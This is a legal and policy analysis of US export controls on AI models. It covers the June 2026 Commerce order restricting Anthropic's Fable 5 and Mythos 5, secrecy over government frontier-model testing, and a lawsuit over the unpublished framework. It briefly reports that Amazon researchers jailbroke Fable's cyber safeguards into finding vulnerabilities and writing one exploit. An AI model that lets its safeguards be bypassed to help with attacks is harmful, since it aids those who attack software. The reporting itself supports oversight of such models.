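Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they had passed the training threshold (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). This is sensible, because keeping a closed model at home achieves little when anyone abroad can download a better one. The exemption also meant that the control would loosen automatically as open models, including Chinese ones, improved.

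The threshold was a crude measure of a model's abilities because it counted the operations used in training, and a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from less computing. The rule also exempted open weights, so a developer could avoid licensing by publishing the file for anyone to download, even though it needed a license to send the same file privately to a company in India.

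The rule did not require a license for conversations with a model, so a customer in India could have kept using the developer's service. Mayer Brown notes that the rule extended controls to weights but did not address whether a model itself counts as technology.

### Eighteen months as a rule that nobody enforced

The rule's first main compliance date was May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told export officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a replacement. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, but many people took the announcement as a repeal. Harvard Law Review, for example, describes BIS as having rescinded the rule in May 2025.

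The confusion is understandable, because Commerce published two versions of its press release. It said it had "announced" a rescission in one and "initiated" a rescission in the other, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The GAO decided in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress but hadn't.

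Exporters could follow the press release and ignore 4E091, but the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the old rule. Cautious companies with foreign partners still had to pay for legal advice, even though the risk of punishment was probably small, since prosecutors would have struggled to explain why a company shouldn't have believed the department's own announcement.

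BIS tried once to fix this before the GAO ruled. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS did not formally repeal the 2025 framework until November 19, 2026, in a rule about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirmed that the government had never enforced the framework.

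When the Commerce Department decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a listed control on weights was still in the regulations. The department didn't base its order on that control. Doing so would have meant reviving a policy it had publicly called ill-conceived, and a control on weights wouldn't have stopped foreign customers from using the models.

### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It released Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

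Researchers at Amazon found a way to get around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the findings, administration officials tried unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an official told Axios for *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

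On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered a bank in Tokyo and also a French engineer at Anthropic's offices in California.

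The order's text restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had never collected proof of citizenship from its customers and had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the order. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations were US ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Nothing changed for Fable 5, the model the public had been using.

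That same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government imposed no licence requirement on OpenAI, but after what had happened to Anthropic, the company must have found the request hard to refuse.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic published four of them:

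- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
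- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security and testing standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable passes those requests to an older model.

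None of these steps limits what foreign nationals may do with the models, although the order had restricted only foreign access. The commitments look much more like conditions for a release than a solution to an export problem. They also resemble what the June executive order on AI asked companies to do voluntarily.

### Why did the government act?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the restriction. Officials supplied several afterwards, and the reasons don't fit together very well.

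One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that account, the danger was that the models were too good at finding flaws. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another senior official instead blamed the company's conduct, citing Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities.

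Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a third explanation to a House committee in July. Members asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI models.

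Anthropic disputes that the evidence justified an order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same examples. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

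Anthropic had an interest in reaching these conclusions, but they are specific enough for others to check. They have some outside support from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The government hasn't published its own technical case.

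There is still a reasonable argument for official caution. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using the most capable hacking tool Anthropic had released. A minor bypass might have been an early sign of a worse one. Anthropic's tests show the examples in the report were harmless enough, but not what a determined attacker might have found by July. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

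Even so, nationality is a poor way to identify dangerous users. A criminal in Ohio with the same jailbreak could do as much damage as one in Romania. The order would make most sense if officials mainly feared foreign governments, and they used it because they could issue an export letter at once but had no power to order a recall. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes the related objection that the order did not cover GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, though in only one of ten attempts.

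The timing was also odd, because President Trump had signed the executive order setting up a voluntary testing process only ten days earlier. The Brennan Center notes in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the classified part of that process could not yet have been running, and that Commerce had only a consulting role in designing it. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since February. The administration's allies deny that this dispute influenced the decision, and no public evidence shows that it did.

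### Do the two legal grounds hold up?

Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. Both provisions have problems besides the question of whether using a model is an export.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The worry is reasonable, since a model that finds unknown software flaws would interest such a service. Mayer Brown thinks the reported abilities of the models gave the government some factual basis. But the firm could find no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

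The government's best defence of a control that reaches beyond Chinese customers is probably that customers can easily hide who they are. A Chinese intelligence officer could evade a narrower control by signing up through a front company in Norway. That would be a good reason to make Anthropic check its customers' identities, but it is a weak reason to cut off a Norwegian hospital and an even weaker reason to cut off an engineer whom Anthropic has already vetted and hired.

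Section 4817(b)(1) lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a new kind of model better because it isn't confined to military intelligence. However, four members of Congress, two from each party, pointed out that the section has its own procedure. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice steps before it singled out the models.

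Kessler's testimony suggests that the department hadn't taken the steps that Congress attached to section 4817. He told the House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because is-informed letters don't require the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. That may be a good answer under section 744.22(b), which creates the power to send such letters, but it doesn't explain how the department could skip the steps in section 4817.

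The Act also requires regulators to weigh three factors before they control an emerging technology, according to Cremean: how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. If a Chinese model could already find the flaws in the Amazon report, as Anthropic says, the first and third factors count against the order. Officials could answer that they were controlling all of the models' capabilities, not just this one, and that no foreign model matched Mythos. They would need evidence for this, and the members of Congress asked for that kind of comparison.

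### Is a prompt an export?

Both grounds depend on a claim BIS had never made before, that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. The model stays on a server, and the user sends it text and gets text back.

BIS had consistently said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the provider doesn't hand over any technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the whole cloud industry has relied on these opinions and that BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, because the technology hasn't been revealed to anyone. Harvard Law Review finds that the concept of a release fits Fable poorly, since a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

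On this reasoning, the legal case for the order was strongest against Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, and weakest against its customers. Yet the letter of June 26 let the engineers work with Mythos and left Fable's customers cut off, so the government kept the part of its order with the least legal support. This makes sense as security policy, because a company knows its employees much better than its subscribers.

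The department could try to close the gap by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If outsiders can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, access might be almost as useful as a copy of the weights.

Distillation is a serious security concern, but it gives weak support for reading the regulations to mean that answering a user's questions exports the model. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do with a lot of work. Yet BIS doesn't treat showing object code to a foreign national as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because the object-code exception applies only inside the United States. Still, distillation takes a vast number of questions, so at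 most it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, not treating one question from a student in Toronto as the export of a frontier model.

Rozenshtein has suggested a more promising theory, that a model's output could count as technology if it contains information someone needs to develop a controlled item. A working design for a controlled missile component would surely qualify, whether a person or a model wrote it. The release would also be clear, because the user receives the answer. This theory would support a rule against certain outputs, or perhaps against offering a model that reliably produces them. It doesn't support Lutnick's letter, in which he named the models themselves without identifying any controlled items they could help someone build.

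Anthropic might have been able to defend itself by citing the exclusion for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible because software that has spread widely is exempt. That seems too generous, since hundreds of millions of people could get answers from Fable but none of them could get its weights, which Anthropic had worked hard to protect. If a paid online service counted as publication, almost any company could escape export control by selling subscriptions.

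The better reading of current law is that remote use of a model isn't an export, although a court might disagree. Advisory opinions don't bind BIS forever, and it can reinterpret terms in its own regulations. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a company that sues has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Cremean finds that courts usually side with the government on export questions, and judges would be especially reluctant to question a warning about cyberattacks.

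### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has been considering, would settle much of this by adding "remote access" to the activities that Commerce may control, alongside exports and transfers. BillTrack50 summarises the definition as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a different location than the item, when that use would pose a serious risk to national security.

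The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Supporters were still campaigning for it in late June. FDD Action argues in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that the bill would close a loophole that lets foreign adversaries rent American chips they aren't allowed to buy.

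The bill matters for models, even though its supporters talk mainly about chips, because it suggests that the Act doesn't already cover remote access. Mayer Brown draws this inference, which is reasonable, especially since BIS had said the same thing for years. It isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has, and courts give limited weight to bills that haven't passed.

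If the bill became law, the government could probably regulate foreign use of a model that runs on American servers, but it would still have to designate the model as a controlled item and show a serious risk. The second requirement would be an improvement on the June letter because the government would have to explain the risk.

### The lawsuit and what came after

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington over the order. Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes. The company also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from emergency economic sanctions. It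 asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

The department lifted the controls a week later, and there seems to be no public report of a ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government could argue that the case is moot because Legion has its model back. Legion could reply that a defendant usually can't end a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct while staying free to resume it. Kessler's testimony would support that reply, since he warned the House committee that BIS can still restrict a model's spread if its developer stays outside the voluntary process, according to S&P Global.

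That remark is probably the most important result of the episode. A developer that disagrees with the government about a release now has to consider that the government could order its product off the market with a letter sent on a Friday evening. The developer might eventually win in court, but a model can lose much of its commercial value in the meantime. The government can therefore get a good deal of compliance even though it may not have the legal power to issue such an order.

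No general control on models has followed. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers remote access, but only to chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models on rented American hardware.

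In this rule, BIS put the licence requirement on the chips and made approval depend on what the data centre would do with them. It didn't treat a Chinese company as receiving an export whenever it logs in to a server in Malaysia. Chips are plainly items, and shipping them abroad is plainly an export, so the rule avoids the weakness in the June letter. The same approach wouldn't work for a model that stays on a server in the United States, because only its answers leave the country.

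Mayer Brown suggests that if BIS wants a lasting control on models, it could use 0Y521, a temporary holding category on the Commerce Control List, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. All developers could then see the same threshold and plan for it. This would be much fairer than a private letter, and officials would have to state their concerns. The weights of such models would again be a listed item, but BIS would still need the Remote Access Security Act, or a judge willing to accept its new reading, before it could safely apply the control to someone who only types a prompt.

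## Who may see the US government's test results on frontier models?

Government officials can see the results, and they decide whether the developer can too. The public can read detailed federal reports on Chinese models but almost nothing comparable on American ones. A presidential order makes some of the results secret. Officials have chosen not to publish much of the rest, and a lawsuit is challenging whether they can withhold it.

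| Material | Who can see it | What keeps it from others |
|---|---|---|
| The government's cyber benchmark | Cleared officials | Executive Order 14409 |
| A model's results on that benchmark | Cleared officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The same order |
| The August 2026 framework for testing models | Officials and participating companies | A White House decision, now defended partly as classification |
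| CAISI's own tests of American models | Officials, and probably the developer | A reported White House instruction |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models | Anyone | Nothing, once CAISI publishes them |
| A developer's own tests | Anyone the developer chooses; state law requires public summaries | Trade secrecy and permitted redactions |

### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

Under Section 3 of the White House order, the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials.

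In the order, the word "classified" describes the benchmarking process, which presumably includes the test tasks, the scoring and the threshold. The order doesn't classify the models or the developers' own tests, and its separate paragraph on the voluntary framework doesn't mention classification. The benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't include a government test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, although an agency could classify that test under the ordinary rules.

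Keeping the test tasks secret is easier to defend than keeping the threshold secret. A developer that can't see the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it, so it has to ask the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps in the system. Outside experts can't check for such gaps without knowing the criteria.

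The order directs the officials to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This gives nobody a right to see the results, not even a developer whose own model the government has tested. The order doesn't specify how an uncleared researcher could receive a result from a classified process. Officials would have to declassify the result or write an unclassified summary.

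The order doesn't make it entirely clear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote that it gives this decision to the NSA director. The text reads more naturally as giving the director the decision about the threshold and leaving sharing to all three officials. The difference could matter because the NSA is probably more cautious about disclosure than the Treasury.

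#### Access before release

A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and a general one, so the public may get the model much later.

The government's access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. As written, these mainly protect the developer from leaks by the government. Developers have good reason to want that protection. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and attempts to break its safeguards, and it points out that federal systems holding such details for several companies would be an attractive target for hackers.

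#### The bar on mandatory licensing

Section 3 ends by saying that it gives officials no power to make developers get a licence or other government approval before they build or release a new model. A company can therefore refuse to take part without breaking the order.

This protection is weaker than it looks because it limits only what officials may do under section 3. The order preserves all existing agency powers, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that felt coerced would have to sue on other grounds.

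### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework is supposed to set out how this works in practice. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House met its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the government would give the details only to participating companies. Staff met with invited companies that week to go through the document, and Nvidia employees attended.

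At that point the White House had declined to publish the framework, though the order required neither publication nor secrecy. CBS News (2026) found the framework still unpublished in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed several things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

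It isn't clear whether the framework applies to open-weight models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the document, describes it as covering models whose developers don't release their code. But Axios's sources said open-source models were discussed at the August meetings, and the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. A startup about to publish a model's weights would want to know whether the government expects access to them for 30 days before release.

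There are good reasons to keep parts of the framework private. For example, it might describe how agencies store unreleased models, which would help someone steal them. But these reasons don't justify hiding who qualifies, how a company applies, or what it has to promise. A voluntary programme works badly if companies can't read the terms before deciding whether to join.

### CAISI's tests

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Most of its reports carry the old name, so "CAISI" is still the clearer label for its work in 2026.

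CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and didn't cover every frontier developer. So the public had no guarantee of seeing the results even before the White House intervened.

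CAISI can get versions of American models that ordinary customers can't. For one comparison in July, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Companies would be reluctant to provide such versions if they thought CAISI would publish everything it found.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The centre also works with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on test methods and evaluations. So its staff may contribute to classified tests, but other agencies lead them. The NSA, for example, is mainly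 responsible for the cyber benchmark.

CAISI's own results are therefore not classified by default. When it withholds a report on an American model, the reason is usually policy or a promise to the developer. Anyone can request an unclassified report under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government would need a legal ground other than classification, such as trade secrecy, to withhold it.

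#### The instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) summarises the news, which came from anonymous sources. The government hasn't published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain.

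Senator Budd, a member of the president's party, objected in a June 26 letter to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser. He supported the NSA's role in protecting the country's networks and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. But he argued that public findings help researchers and developers build on each other's work, and that CAISI's reports had steered American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

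CAISI kept publishing, but mostly about Chinese models. By the end of the year NIST listed reports on three Chinese open-weight models released since the instruction: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also listed two guidance documents, one on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is too broad, although it is fairly accurate for research on American models.

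#### Do Chinese and American models get different treatment?

Published test reports already treated American and Chinese models differently before the June instruction. The last separate report on an American model in NIST's list covers a joint test with the UK's institute, from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Since CAISI got its current mission in June 2025, its reports on individual models have been about Chinese ones.

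American models still appear in those reports for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names them and gives their scores. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the results were:

| Model | Share of attack milestones reached |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (US) | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 38.1% |
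| GLM-5.2 (China) | 21.4% |

CAISI released this assessment on July 17, more than a month after the reported instruction, so the instruction probably did not ban every public statement about American capabilities.

Six days later, CAISI published a less specific report, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. The text gives only an average for those American models and doesn't name them. The change could reflect a stricter publication policy, but two reports are too few to tell.

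CAISI has a fair reason to treat the two countries' models differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation and had no confidential information to protect. Any well-funded laboratory could repeat most of the work. American developers give CAISI access to closed models under agreements, and they might stop if it published embarrassing results.

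Security is a less convincing reason to withhold headline results. CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. If officials believed that headline results were dangerous because they point attackers towards useful models, this result should have been one of the first they withheld. Learning that a closed American model is good at hacking would help an attacker much less, because the developer can monitor and block its users.

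The GLM-5.2 report also shows that CAISI can publish scores without giving away its tests. It describes several private benchmarks in a few sentences each but omits the questions. The same approach would work for American models, at least for headline scores.

Under the current approach, Americans learn more about the dangers of foreign models than about those of the models most of them use. The approach also looks partisan. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, and a testing body that publishes only on its country's rivals will struggle to persuade foreigners that its work is neutral.

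The centre is also in a weak position to insist on publication. ABC News reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. The report also cites two anonymous former government officials, who said that officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, but neither outcome would make more of the centre's reports public.

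Without official reports, the public may hear about CAISI's findings mainly from the companies it tests. Anthropic, for example, announced that CAISI's researchers had judged Fable's safeguards extremely strong, but NIST lists no CAISI report on those safeguards. Companies have little reason to volunteer unfavourable findings, so the results they publicise will tend to be flattering.

### The lawsuit over the framework

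Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

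Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". This is overstated, because a president doesn't need a statute to invite companies to cooperate. But the criticism has some merit if companies cooperate because they fear being treated as Anthropic was. In that case the framework works like a regulation, and the companies and the public should be able to read it.

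Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a full search by September 15 and, by September 30, the release of all releasable records with a list justifying anything withheld. The first records arrived quickly, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. They showed that the White House science adviser and the US Chief Technology Officer had taken part in the discussions.

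The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. Protect Democracy asked for four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would coordinate work on software flaws
- documents naming the "trusted partners"
- records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On October 30, the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says it did so despite the September agreement to search for records. The refusal didn't necessarily breach that agreement, because agreeing to search for records doesn't usually waive the right to withhold them.

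Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages.

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

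Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged government material such as legal advice and internal deliberations.

#### How strong are the government's grounds?

By invoking Exemption 1, the government is now saying that the framework itself is classified. Executive Order 14409 doesn't say that it is, and officials had already gone through the document with companies in August. They could lawfully have shown a classified document to cleared employees, or classified it later. The general classification order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under the direction of an agency's senior leadership and one document at a time.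 A judge could ask who made the decision to classify the framework and when.

The government has a decent case for withholding some details. Judges usually defer to officials on national security, and the framework may explain how agencies protect the models they receive. But the government says it can't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to believe, because the president published the document's basic outline in June. The 30-day limit, for example, is already in the Federal Register, so the government could surely release it.

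Exemption 3 seems a poor fit for the framework. The 2015 statute keeps what companies tell the government about cyber threats and defences confidential, to encourage them to share it. Government officials wrote the framework, so it isn't obviously information that a company shared. The exemption might still cover a few passages that reveal a company's defences.

Exemption 5 is strongest for the draft executive order, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That suggests the search found no separate, finished legal opinion, although one could exist outside the narrowed request. The exemption is weaker for the framework because it generally protects the debate that leads to a policy, and courts are less willing to protect a final policy that an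 agency applies to outsiders.

The messages about trusted partners are more sensitive. Officials say they drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A company's customer list has commercial value, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which hospitals or power companies have early access to a powerful hacking tool. A count of the partners, or a list of their industries, would reveal much less.

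The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. They have been helping to decide which companies get early access to the strongest models, under criteria that those companies' competitors can't see. A company left off the list can't find out why, even if every choice was sensible.

As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on the exemptions. A judge could inspect the documents privately and order the government to release parts of them.

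### Can developers still publish their own results?

As far as the public record shows, a developer may publish tests that it designed and ran itself. Nothing in Executive Order 14409 prevents this, and a government order to stay silent would be a prior restraint.

A developer's cleared employees can't repeat what they read in the government's classified assessment of a model. They may not even be able to say that the model passed the threshold, since that fact could be classified too. Developers therefore have good reason to finish and write up their own evaluations before they receive the government's results.

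The framework could also require a participant, by agreement, to delay a report, show it to officials first, or leave out some results. Anthropic has already promised to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, but it hasn't promised officials a veto. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework requires more than that.

#### California and New York

California law requires the largest developers to publish some results. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

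A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company can therefore leave a classified NSA assessment out of its public report without breaking state law.

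SB 53 lets a company decide what national security requires without asking a federal official, who might know more about the danger and would have less interest in hiding a bad result. A company could describe an embarrassing finding as a security risk and remove it. The law offers some protection against this by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem in a passage nobody outside the company had read.

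California also receives information that the public doesn't. Large developers have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. The state could learn from them about a dangerous model before its release, although an emergency office may not have the technical staff to make much use of them.

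New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's. The original provision was a good idea, because a company is less likely to abuse redactions if a regulator can read the full text.

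### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

Outside auditors may soon see more of the companies' work. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

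The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The companies also choose their auditors and presumably pay them, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending their clients. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under professional rules and government supervision that took decades to develop.

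It isn't publicly clear who will read the auditors' findings. ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' promises. The government could require the auditors to report to CAISI, or ask companies to publish a short statement of each audit's conclusions. If the auditors report only to the companies that hire them, outsiders will learn about a serious problem only if a company discloses it.

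## Does Chinese law treat weights and evaluation results as state secrets or controlled technology?

Chinese officials have more power over private technology than American officials do, because they can classify a company's work even if the state doesn't own it. There is no public sign that they have classified a commercial AI model, and Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of the world's best open models. Export law is changing faster, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on the most advanced Chinese models. Companies must already register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad.

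| Measure | Status | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Law, revised in 2024 | Technology or test results that officials classify |
| Data Security Law | Law since 2021 | Weights or test results, if an authority lists them as important or core data |
| Export Control Law | Law since 2020 | Dual-use technology and related data |
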